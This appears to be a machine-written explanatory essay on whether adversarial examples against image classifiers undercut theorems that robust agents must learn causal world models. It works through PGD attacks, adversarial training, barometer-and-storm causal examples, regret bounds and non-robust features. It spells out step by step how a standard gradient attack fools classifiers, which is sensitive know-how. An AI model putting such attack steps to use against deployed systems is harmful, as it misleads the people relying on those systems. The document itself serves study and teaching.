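# Do adversarial examples undermine the claim that robust models track causal structure?

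## The claim, the challenge and the terms needed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Researchers have studied these inputs mostly in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, for example as "frog" or "truck". Image classifiers often do very well on ordinary pictures but fail on almost every picture that an attacker has altered. According to a separate line of theory that began in 2024, any system that can cope with enough changes in its surroundings must have learned how causes and effects in those surroundings fit together. The question is whether the classifiers' failures undermine this claim.

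*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. The researchers trained ResNet50, a standard network design, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.1% of test pictures correctly. A digital picture stores the brightness of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attack that could change each of these numbers by up to 3 reduced accuracy to 3.7%, and one that could change them by up to 8 reduced it to 0.7%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the attack steered the network to wrong answers rather than just making the pictures hard to read.

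The term "adversarial examples" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they found that they could switch a network's prediction more or less at will by making an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image. Images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different examples, an effect now known as transfer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reproduces the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change no human viewer could detect.

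### What the attacker may do, and how the attack works

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) formally defines a picture x′ as an adversarial example to a picture x if x′ lies within a set distance of x, both belong to the same true class, and the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly. The condition about the true class matters because if the retouching had really turned a cat into a dog, a network that answered "dog" would be right. Nobody has a formula for the true class of a picture, so in practice researchers choose a distance small enough that they can assume the class is unchanged.

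The perturbation set, written S, is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. In most image research, S contains every change that moves each brightness value up or down by at most some limit ε, and all the values can change at once. Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 steps is written as 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The limit must be small enough that classification remains possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which would defeat any classifier. S can also contain other kinds of change, such as a pattern printed on a pair of glasses. Buckner describes one that led face-recognition software to mistake a 40-year-old man for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of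 the time.

Even a tight limit leaves too many possible pictures for an attacker to try one by one. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers, and a limit of 8 allows up to 17 values for each of them, giving roughly 10 to the power 3,780 possible pictures around a single photograph. The attacker can instead use the network's loss, L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. From the network's parameters, θ, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each brightness value would increase the loss.

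Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, uses this in three steps:

1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation set around the original picture.
2. Move every brightness value by a small fixed amount α, in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has strayed past the limit back to the nearest allowed one. This is the "projection". Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and sgn for the sign (plus or minus) of each entry of the gradient:

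$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

For their hardest test on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Without the random start, a brightness value that begins at 120 would pass through 122, 124 and 126 to 128 if the loss kept growing as the value rose. The next step would take it to 130, and the projection would put it back at 128. Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps, each a tenth of the limit, in a "targeted" version, where the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

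PGD searches for an alteration that fools the network, but it can fail to find one that exists. Accuracy measured under PGD is therefore an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think such misses are rare, at least among attacks that rely on gradients. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence about those networks, though not a guarantee.

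### Average case and worst case

Two formulas capture the gap between 94.1% and 0.7%. Let D be the distribution that pictures x and their correct labels y come from. The average-case risk of a classifier is its expected loss:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The worst-case risk has a maximum inside the expectation:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

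Here δ is the change that the attacker adds. The attacker picks the most damaging change for each picture, but the pictures still come from D, and the worst-case risk is still an average over them. Because the attacker may leave a picture unchanged, the worst-case risk is never below the average-case risk. If the loss counts errors, the network of Crawford and colleagues has an average-case risk of about 0.06 and a worst-case risk of at least 0.99 at 8/255.

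Average-case robustness means a low expected loss over inputs drawn from some distribution, not necessarily the training distribution. A distribution shift is a change since training in the process that produces the inputs, as when photographs come from a new camera or are taken in fog. To measure robustness to such a shift, we replace D in the first formula with the new distribution. The formula still has no maximum, which matters because a disturbance chosen to increase the loss can have a very different effect from a random one of the same size.

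Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how differently random noise and adversarial changes affect a network. Their network, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with a one-step attack. Training with random noise, which raised or lowered each pixel by the maximum the attack allowed, still left an error rate of 86.2% on adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. They argued that random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on the network, whereas the attack changes every pixel in the direction that increases the error.

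Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, chooses the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case risk. In practice, the training program attacks each picture, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered version, and repeats this many times. This greatly improves accuracy under attack but lowers it on untouched pictures. The adversarially trained copy of Crawford and colleagues' network scored 87.8% on untouched pictures, about six points below the original, and 61.6% under attack at 8/255. When the limit doubled to 16/255, its accuracy dropped to 14.2%. A claim that a model is robust in the worst case is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the perturbation set.

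### A barometer and a storm

Two events are correlated when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. Events can be correlated without either causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) includes the usual example of a barometer and a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm that arrives soon afterwards, but the barometer's fall does not cause the storm.

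Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days. Storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. The barometer reads "low" on 95% of low-pressure days and, by mistake, on 5% of the others. Then a storm follows on 18% of all days but on 59% of days when the barometer reads "low", so a forecaster can predict storms fairly well from the barometer alone.

Now suppose someone turns the dial to "low" by hand. This is an intervention, an outside change to one part of a system that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. The person must choose the setting independently of the weather, for instance by tossing a coin. The same encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an experimenter who looked at the air pressure before choosing a setting would bring the correlation back. With a proper intervention the correlation disappears, and the chance of a storm is 18% whatever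 the dial shows.

A causal model is enough to work this out in advance. It consists of a graph, here with one arrow from pressure to barometer and another from pressure to storm, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Without interventions, the joint probability is the product P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). To predict the result of turning the dial, one deletes the barometer's factor and keeps the rest, which gives a storm probability of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. Both the 59% and the 18% can be calculated from a long record of past weather, but one needs the graph to tell which is the probability of a storm after the dial is turned.

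### What "tracking causal structure" would mean

"Tracks causal structure" has a modest and a demanding reading when applied to a classifier. On the modest reading, the classifier's answers depend on the properties of a picture that would change the correct label if altered, and on nothing else. The demanding reading comes from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which treats classification as a decision in which the system observes some features, picks a label, and loses utility when the label is wrong. In the paper's example of a supervised learning task, the label causes the features, much as a cat in front of a camera causes the pattern of pixels, and changing the pixels would not affect the cat. A classifier tracks causal structure in this sense if one could reconstruct that causal relationship and its probabilities from how the classifier's decisions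 vary under interventions.

An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, has more to track, since its own actions may be among the causes. For example, a sailor deciding whether to leave harbour will ignore the barometer after hearing that a child has been playing with it, if the sailor understands the instrument. By varying what the sailor is told and noting at what odds the decision changes, an observer could work out how likely the sailor thinks a storm is in each situation, and what the sailor thinks causes what. An agent can have a causal world model in this sense, whether the model is stored inside it in readable form or can only be recovered from its behaviour.

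"World model" on its own is a looser term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an estimate, with limited error, of the probability of each next state of the environment when the agent takes a given action in a given state.

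### The inference and the challenge

The argument from robustness to causal knowledge runs as follows:

1. A system that is robust to enough shifts in its environment must have a causal model of that environment.
2. This system is robust.
3. So this system has a causal model of its environment.

Richens and Everitt proved a version of premise 1 in which "robust" means keeping regret small under a large range of interventions. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy in the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a counterpart for agents that are competent at enough multi-step goals, and Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Premise 2, by contrast, concerns one particular system,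 and the evidence for it normally comes from test scores.

Adversarial examples challenge premise 2. A network that scores 0.7% on pictures that look unchanged to a person is not robust, so on a plain reading the premise is false. A defender can answer that the network is robust on average, even across many natural shifts. That may well be true, but "robust" then means different things in the two premises, and the conclusion follows only if average-case robustness is enough for the theorem. The defender also cannot easily dismiss attacks as the wrong kind of change, because Richens and Everitt mention adversarial robustness, alongside moved objects and noisy inputs, among their examples of shifts that arise from interventions.

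Ten years before the theorems, Goodfellow and colleagues made a stronger claim than the challenge to premise 2. They took adversarial examples to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning "the true underlying concepts", and compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade with nothing behind it. If premise 2 fails, statement 3 loses its support but could still be true. Concluding that the system has no causal model requires the further premise that a system with such a model would not fail in this way.

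How much the failures reveal also depends on why they happen, and there are two main explanations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, hold that classifiers trained only for accuracy learn any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people, and that attackers alter those patterns. The other explanation, reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is that an attack pushes the picture off the data manifold, the thin region in the space of all possible pixel combinations that natural pictures lie on or near.

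## What robustness must include before it forces a causal model

Premise 1 of the argument, that a robust system must have a causal model, is true for only some kinds of robustness. Richens and Everitt proved their version by showing how an observer can work out the causal model from the agent's decisions alone.

### Decisions, shifts and mixtures of shifts

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the environment, a decision node for the agent's choice, and a utility node for the payoff. For the sailor with the barometer, the chance nodes are the air pressure, the barometer reading and the storm. The decision is whether to leave harbour, and the utility depends on that decision and the storm. A dashed link from the barometer reading to the decision shows that the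 sailor can see the reading when deciding. Like any causal model, the diagram comes with probabilities for the chance variables, but it leaves the decision to the agent, which chooses a policy, a rule that gives a decision for each possible observation.

The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change the value of one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are setting the barometer to "low" whatever it would have shown, swapping "yes" and "no", and moving an object three steps to the left. Richens and Everitt avoid more general interventions because some of them would make a variable depend on one of its own effects. Ruling out such loops requires knowing the graph, which the observer is still trying to find.

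A local intervention can leave a variable dependent on its causes. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives the example of someone who tosses a coin, then rolls a six-sided die after heads and a twelve-sided die after tails. If an intervention adds one to every roll and turns a 12 into a 1, the chance of a 4 is 1/6 after heads and 1/12 after tails, so the roll still depends on the coin.

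A mixture of local interventions performs each of several interventions with a set probability. For example, adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of many small translations. An intervention can force all the variables to any combination of values, and a mixture can produce each combination with any probability, so mixtures can produce every possible distribution over the environment's variables. An agent that is robust to all mixtures can cope with all of these distributions.

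### Finding a probability from a change of guess

Suppose a hidden variable Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. An agent must guess Y without observing anything, and earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. An observer wants to infer this probability from the agent's guesses.

The observer announces that, with probability q, an intervention will force Y to be 0. The chance that Y equals 1 is then 0.8 × (1 − q). The agent does best to guess 1 while this chance is above one half, and to guess 0 once it falls below. The best guess therefore switches where

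$$0.8\,(1 - q) = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.375$$

The observer tries many values of q, sees the guess change at 0.375, and works backwards to get 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws q at random many times and estimates the switching point from how often the agent makes each decision.

The observer must also know the agent's utility function. If a right guess of 1 were worth twice as much as a right guess of 0, the agent would keep guessing 1 until q reached about 0.583, and an observer who did not know about the difference would infer the wrong probability.

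Real agents are not perfect, so suppose the agent may incur a regret of up to 0.05. At a given q, the expected payoffs of the two guesses differ by 1.6 × (1 − q) − 1. Either guess is within the limit when this difference is between −0.05 and 0.05, which is the case for q between about 0.344 and 0.406. The agent may switch guesses anywhere in this range, so the observer's estimate of the probability lies between about 0.76 and 0.84. In general, if the permitted regret is δ, the estimate lies between 0.8 / (1 + δ) and 0.8 / (1 − δ), so halving a small regret roughly halves the error.

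As long as nobody intervenes, no agent can do better than one that always guesses 1. But this agent's guess never switches, and it would guess the same whether the true probability were 0.6 or 0.99, so we can infer almost nothing about what it has learned from its optimal performance under the original conditions.

### From probabilities to arrows

To test whether one variable causes another, the observer repeats the procedure while holding the suspected cause at different values. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through a case with two binary variables, A and B, where the agent must guess A. First the observer forces B to be 0. The agent guesses that A is 0, and switches its guess once the probability that the observer forces A to be 1 reaches about 0.286. By the same calculation as before, A equals 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0.

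Next the observer forces B to be 1, and the agent guesses that A is 1. This time the observer has to force A to be 0, and the agent switches its guess at about 0.444, so A equals 0 with probability 0.1 when B is 1. Since 0.7 and 0.1 differ, changing B changes A, and the observer draws an arrow from B to A.

By contrast, a forecaster who understands barometers will switch at the same point whether the observer forces the dial to "low" or to "high", so the observer draws no arrow from the barometer to the storm.

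With more variables, B might affect A only through a third variable. The observer therefore fixes all the other variables and changes B alone, so any remaining effect on A must be direct. The full procedure works backwards from the utility, starting with the variables that directly affect it, then moving to their causes, and so on. Each step uses the probabilities found in the earlier steps.

Regret makes the causal graph uncertain as well as the probabilities. Suppose Y equals 1 with probability 0.80 when X is 0 and 0.82 when X is 1. With a permitted regret of 0.05, the observer's estimates of these probabilities could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84 and from 0.78 to 0.86, respectively. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot tell whether there is an arrow from X to Y.

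### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is the general result for perfect agents. In almost all environments that meet two conditions, explained below, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. Upstream variables include those that affect the payoff only because the agent can observe them, such as the barometer that informs the sailor's decision. The theorem does not cover variables with no influence on the payoff.

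Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. Write σ for a shift, Σ for the set of all mixtures of local interventions, π<sub>σ</sub> for the agent's policy under σ, and π\*<sub>σ</sub> for the best policy under σ. The agent must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma$$

The observer can then recover every probability in the causal model with an error of at most γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small compared with the best achievable utility. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows for effects about as weak as the regret.

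The condition combines an average with a worst case. Under any one shift, only expected utility counts, so the agent may fail on some inputs if they are rare enough or the failures reduce utility by a small enough amount. But the limit applies to each shift separately, so an agent that does well on average over many shifts and very badly under one does not meet the condition.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best policy for any shift and any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Other researchers had already established this for exact models. If the model's probabilities are off by at most ε, the resulting regret grows in proportion to ε. Together, Theorems 2 and 3 show that an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret under all these shifts.

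The proportional error applies only to small regrets, but Richens and Everitt also tested larger ones in a simulation. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables and one binary decision. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret limit. With a limit of 30% of the original difference in payoff between the two decisions, their algorithm still found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with about 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow. So in environments this simple, an agent's decisions can reveal the causal structure even if the agent is not close to perfect.

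### What the conditions rule out

The phrase "almost all environments" excludes cases in which effects on the payoff cancel exactly. Suppose X affects only how widely Y scatters around zero, and the payoff is Y plus an amount that depends on the decision. Changing X doesn't change the expected payoff of any decision, so no decision can reveal anything about X. An environment picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being such a case. This is the least troubling of the conditions, although near-cancellations can occur and would leave effects too weak to detect from an imperfect agent.

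Another condition, domain dependence, is that no single policy is best under every distribution. If umbrellas weighed nothing and cost nothing, a walker could carry one every day without knowing anything about rain. The condition also fails if the agent can see everything its payoff depends on, because it can then respond to what it sees.

The shifts must also reach every variable in the environment, including those the agent cannot observe, and the list of variables must include all common causes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to have learned at least some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. Tests of image classifiers on natural shifts such as fog, noise or a new camera cover a tiny part of the theorem's family of shifts, and an adversarial attack on an image may not belong to that family.

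In the proof, the agent knows which shift has occurred, just as the guessing agent knows q. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but must make good decisions without first experimenting on the patients. They argue that the theorem also covers agents that do not know the shift. An agent that performs well without this information could receive it and ignore it, so the harder task of acting without it requires all the knowledge that the easier task does.

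The logic is sound but less helpful than it seems, because an uninformed agent often cannot meet the regret limit. In the guessing example, an agent that does not know q must behave the same way whatever q is. If it always guesses 1, its regret is 1 when the observer always forces Y to be 0, and if it always guesses 0, its regret is 0.6 when the observer never intervenes. Even the best random mixture of guesses has a worst-case regret of 0.375. A classifier usually receives a photograph and no description of how conditions have changed, so it must get any information about the shift from the photograph itself.

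A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, criticises this part of the set-up. Real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the world, whereas the agent in the theorem learns about them from outside the causal graph. The post also questions the use of shifts that hide some of the agent's observations, which Richens and Everitt count as local interventions. Hiding the barometer from the sailor changes what the sailor can see, but fixing the dial at one reading would also influence anyone else who looked at it. If the post is right, the theorem still holds, but the agent must be robust to one more kind of change than the definition of a local intervention covers.

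In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) show how an agent could plan without knowing which shift has occurred. Their agent starts with a causal model, assigns probabilities to the possible shifts and the possible states of the world, and updates both after each observation. They point out that different shifts can look the same. Suppose a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. The results alone can't show whether someone is turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

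The theorem also limits what training can guarantee. A classifier that sees enough labelled pictures can learn how often each kind of picture goes with each label, but those frequencies are generally compatible with the label causing the picture or the reverse. Low regret under all known shifts to pictures and labels requires knowing which is the cause, so Richens and Everitt conclude that no training method can guarantee low regret from such data alone without further assumptions. Unlabelled pictures from the shifted environments can help, because if the label is the cause, a change in how common the labels are will change the pictures. This is a reason to doubt that a network trained in the ordinary way on one fixed collection of photographs meets the theorem's condition, even before anyone tests it with adversarial examples.

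### Agents whose decisions change the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect any part of the environment that matters to the payoff. Classification meets this assumption, since labelling a photograph "frog" does not change the frog, but most tasks for robots and other acting systems do not. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an AI system that controls a lawn sprinkler and receives a reward when the grass is wet and a penalty for running the sprinkler. Its decision affects whether the grass is wet, which in turn affects the payoff.

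Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that agents that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even when their decisions influence the payoff through the environment ("mediation"). Their algorithm extends the method for finding switching points, and they apply it to settings with several agents and to tasks with many steps.

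The extension requires strong assumptions. In their earlier workshop paper on the algorithm, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the agent is optimal under every mixture, which excludes agents with even a small regret. The observer must also know part of the causal model in advance, including which variables the decision directly affects, what else causes those variables, and the probability that they take each value. In the sprinkler example, the observer would have to know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and could then discover how the month affects the rain.

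The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. An observer could use it on a diagram with a few nodes, but not on one with a node for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. For problems of that size, a causal model may be recoverable in principle but not in practice.

### Competence at many goals

An agent can also be flexible by achieving many goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and colleagues studied this case in an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. When it takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, P<sub>ss′</sub>(a). The agent can reach any state from any other.

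A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Their Theorem 1 is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

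$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again relies on a switch between two options. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with probability 0.8. An observer gives it the goal of pulling the lever ten times and having the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The observer designs the goal so that the robot's actions reveal which alternative it is pursuing. When r is 7, the door has a 68% chance of opening more than r times, so the robot should pursue the second alternative. When r is 8, that chance is only 38%, so the robot should pursue the first. The switch at 8 out of 10 shows that the probability is around 0.8, and more pulls would give a more precise estimate.

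Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. For a transition with a probability of 0.8 and an agent that fails half the time, the error bound is 0.08 at depth 101 and 0.008 at depth 10,001. The agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal up to depth n, because the proof uses only n of them. Its failure rate must be limited on each of those n goals, although Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models in an experiment with agents that failed completely on some goals.

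The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of one half is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent could treat such a transition as impossible and still meet the condition. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need to learn only the more common transitions.

The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which Richens and colleagues define as agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. To be optimal, such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If one lever opens a door more often than another, the agent should pull it, whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.1. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

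An image classifier gives one answer per picture and has no sequence of subgoals, so the 2025 theorem provides no reason to think it has a world model. The 2024 theorem can apply to one-step decisions because it relies on changes in the environment. In the guessing example, the announced probability q played the same role as long sequences of subgoals in the 2025 theorem.

The two theorems also differ in how much causal knowledge the agent must have. To plan for goals in an unchanging environment, an agent needs to know how likely each next state is after each action. Suppose the state consists of the air pressure and the barometer reading. The agent must know which combinations are likely to come next, but those probabilities are almost always compatible with either variable causing the other. The causal direction makes no difference to its plans until someone turns the dial by hand. Richens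 and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. An agent that achieves many goals must still know what its own actions lead to, which is causal knowledge of a kind. Exactly how much more it needs is an open question.

### Having the information and using it

Richens and Everitt call the policy of a robust agent "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Anyone who had the complete policy, covering every observation and every shift, could calculate the model from it, and Theorem 3 shows how to calculate a good policy from the model. This equivalence does not determine how the agent makes its decisions.

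A device could do the guessing task with a single rule, which is to answer 1 if the announced q is below 0.375 and 0 otherwise. It would be a perfect agent for this task, and an observer could recover the probability of 0.8 from its answers, even though no part of it stands for Y and it never calculates a probability.

One could plausibly reply that 0.375 is just 0.8 in another form, and that such shortcuts work only in tiny environments. There are infinitely many mixtures, so no finite device could store a separate answer for each. A system that did well in a complicated environment would have to calculate its answers from something more compact, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. But this is an additional argument about efficient storage and computation, which neither theorem contains.

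The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes the same distinction and argues that "world model" in the paper's title is misleading. On this view, a system has a world model if it has an internal part that represents the world and that the rest of the system uses. The theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares it to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles follow certain rules behaves as if maximising a utility function, but not that the person has such a function in mind. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their result, writing that it proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model, for example to plan.

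Evidence that a system uses a world model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a study by Li and colleagues (2022) of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be circular if used to show that a system has a world model. The test requires the system to respond correctly to interventions, and by the 2024 theorem that comes close to assuming a causal model.

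An agent can also have a model that the theorems don't reveal. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may learn a good model of its environment but still exceed the regret limit because it plans badly. Their algorithm might then fail to recover the model from the agent's behaviour, though researchers could still find it by examining the agent's internal activity.

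## The view that adversarial examples exploit predictive features

A network that fails under attack may have learned patterns that were never really in the data, or it may have learned real patterns that an attacker can alter. Ilyas and colleagues defend the second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. On this view, a network can fail under attack without having made any mistake about its training data.

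### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a single number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or combine the brightness of certain pixels in a way that means nothing to people. They shift and scale each feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

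$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

So a useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is also γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging change in the perturbation set S:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. This means it predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse the correlation. Whether a feature is robust depends on S, so the same feature can be robust when pixels may change by up to 2 steps and non-robust when they may change by up to 8.

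In this framework, a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and uses the sign of the total as its prediction. Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that reduces the loss, robust or not. In adversarial training, relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse can increase the loss.

### Ten thousand weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already shown how features of this kind can arise in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Suppose each input contains 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right class 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

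An attacker can now move every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, which changes the mean from 0.02 to −0.02 and reduces accuracy to 2.3%. No single feature looks unusual afterwards, because each moves by only 4% of its standard deviation, and none of them individually mattered much before the attack.

The inputs also have one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Moving it by 0.04 cannot turn +1 into −1. By the definitions above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which the attack reduces to 0.86. The average of the weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, is almost as useful on ordinary data, at 0.89, but the attack reduces its usefulness to −0.89.

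A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack. But the best rule for ordinary inputs uses both kinds of feature. With these numbers, it is right about 99.2% of the time on ordinary inputs and about 9.8% of the time under attack. Maximizing average accuracy alone would lead to this rule even if every probability were known exactly, so the rule isn't the result of too little data or poor training.

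Tsipras and colleagues proved that every highly accurate classifier for this task is vulnerable. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct therefore looks like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. On at least four-fifths of them it must follow the weak features, which point to the wrong class under attack. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. More generally, a classifier with error rate e on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19e under attack.

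The model also explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Another classifier trained on fresh data from the same source will rely on the same weak features, so the same attack will work on it.

Real pictures differ from this model in at least two ways. The model's weak features are independent of each other once the label is known, whereas neighbouring pixels usually vary together. The model also rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust, but people seem to be both when they look at photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, and that training may produce a fragile classifier even where a robust and accurate one exists. Ilyas and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional example of this, in which one boundary between the classes is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces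 a fragile one.

As a partial check on real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They add that with limited data, some of the weak correlations may be chance patterns in the training set, and relying on those would be a learning error.

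### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues describe the same vulnerability in geometric terms. In their model, each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The clouds are centred on μ and −μ and have the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate rule is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sign}\left(x^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right)$$

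The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the points vary little, because a small difference there is strong evidence about the class.

For example, suppose two classes differ in two measurements. The first has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the first gives 84.1% accuracy and the second gives 97.7%. The most accurate rule uses both, weights the second 40 times as heavily per unit as the first, and reaches 98.7% accuracy.

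An attacker who can move a point by up to 0.2 will move it almost entirely along the second measurement, where 0.2 is four standard deviations, and accuracy falls to 9.0%. If the classifier used only the first measurement, an attacker with the same limit would reduce its accuracy from 84.1% to 78.8%. The classifier that uses both is vulnerable because it measures distance relative to the spread of the data, while the attacker's limit is the same for both measurements.

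Ilyas and colleagues calculated the damage for an attacker who pays a penalty C for large changes. If the variances in the separate directions are σ₁ to σ<sub>d</sub>, the attack increases the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

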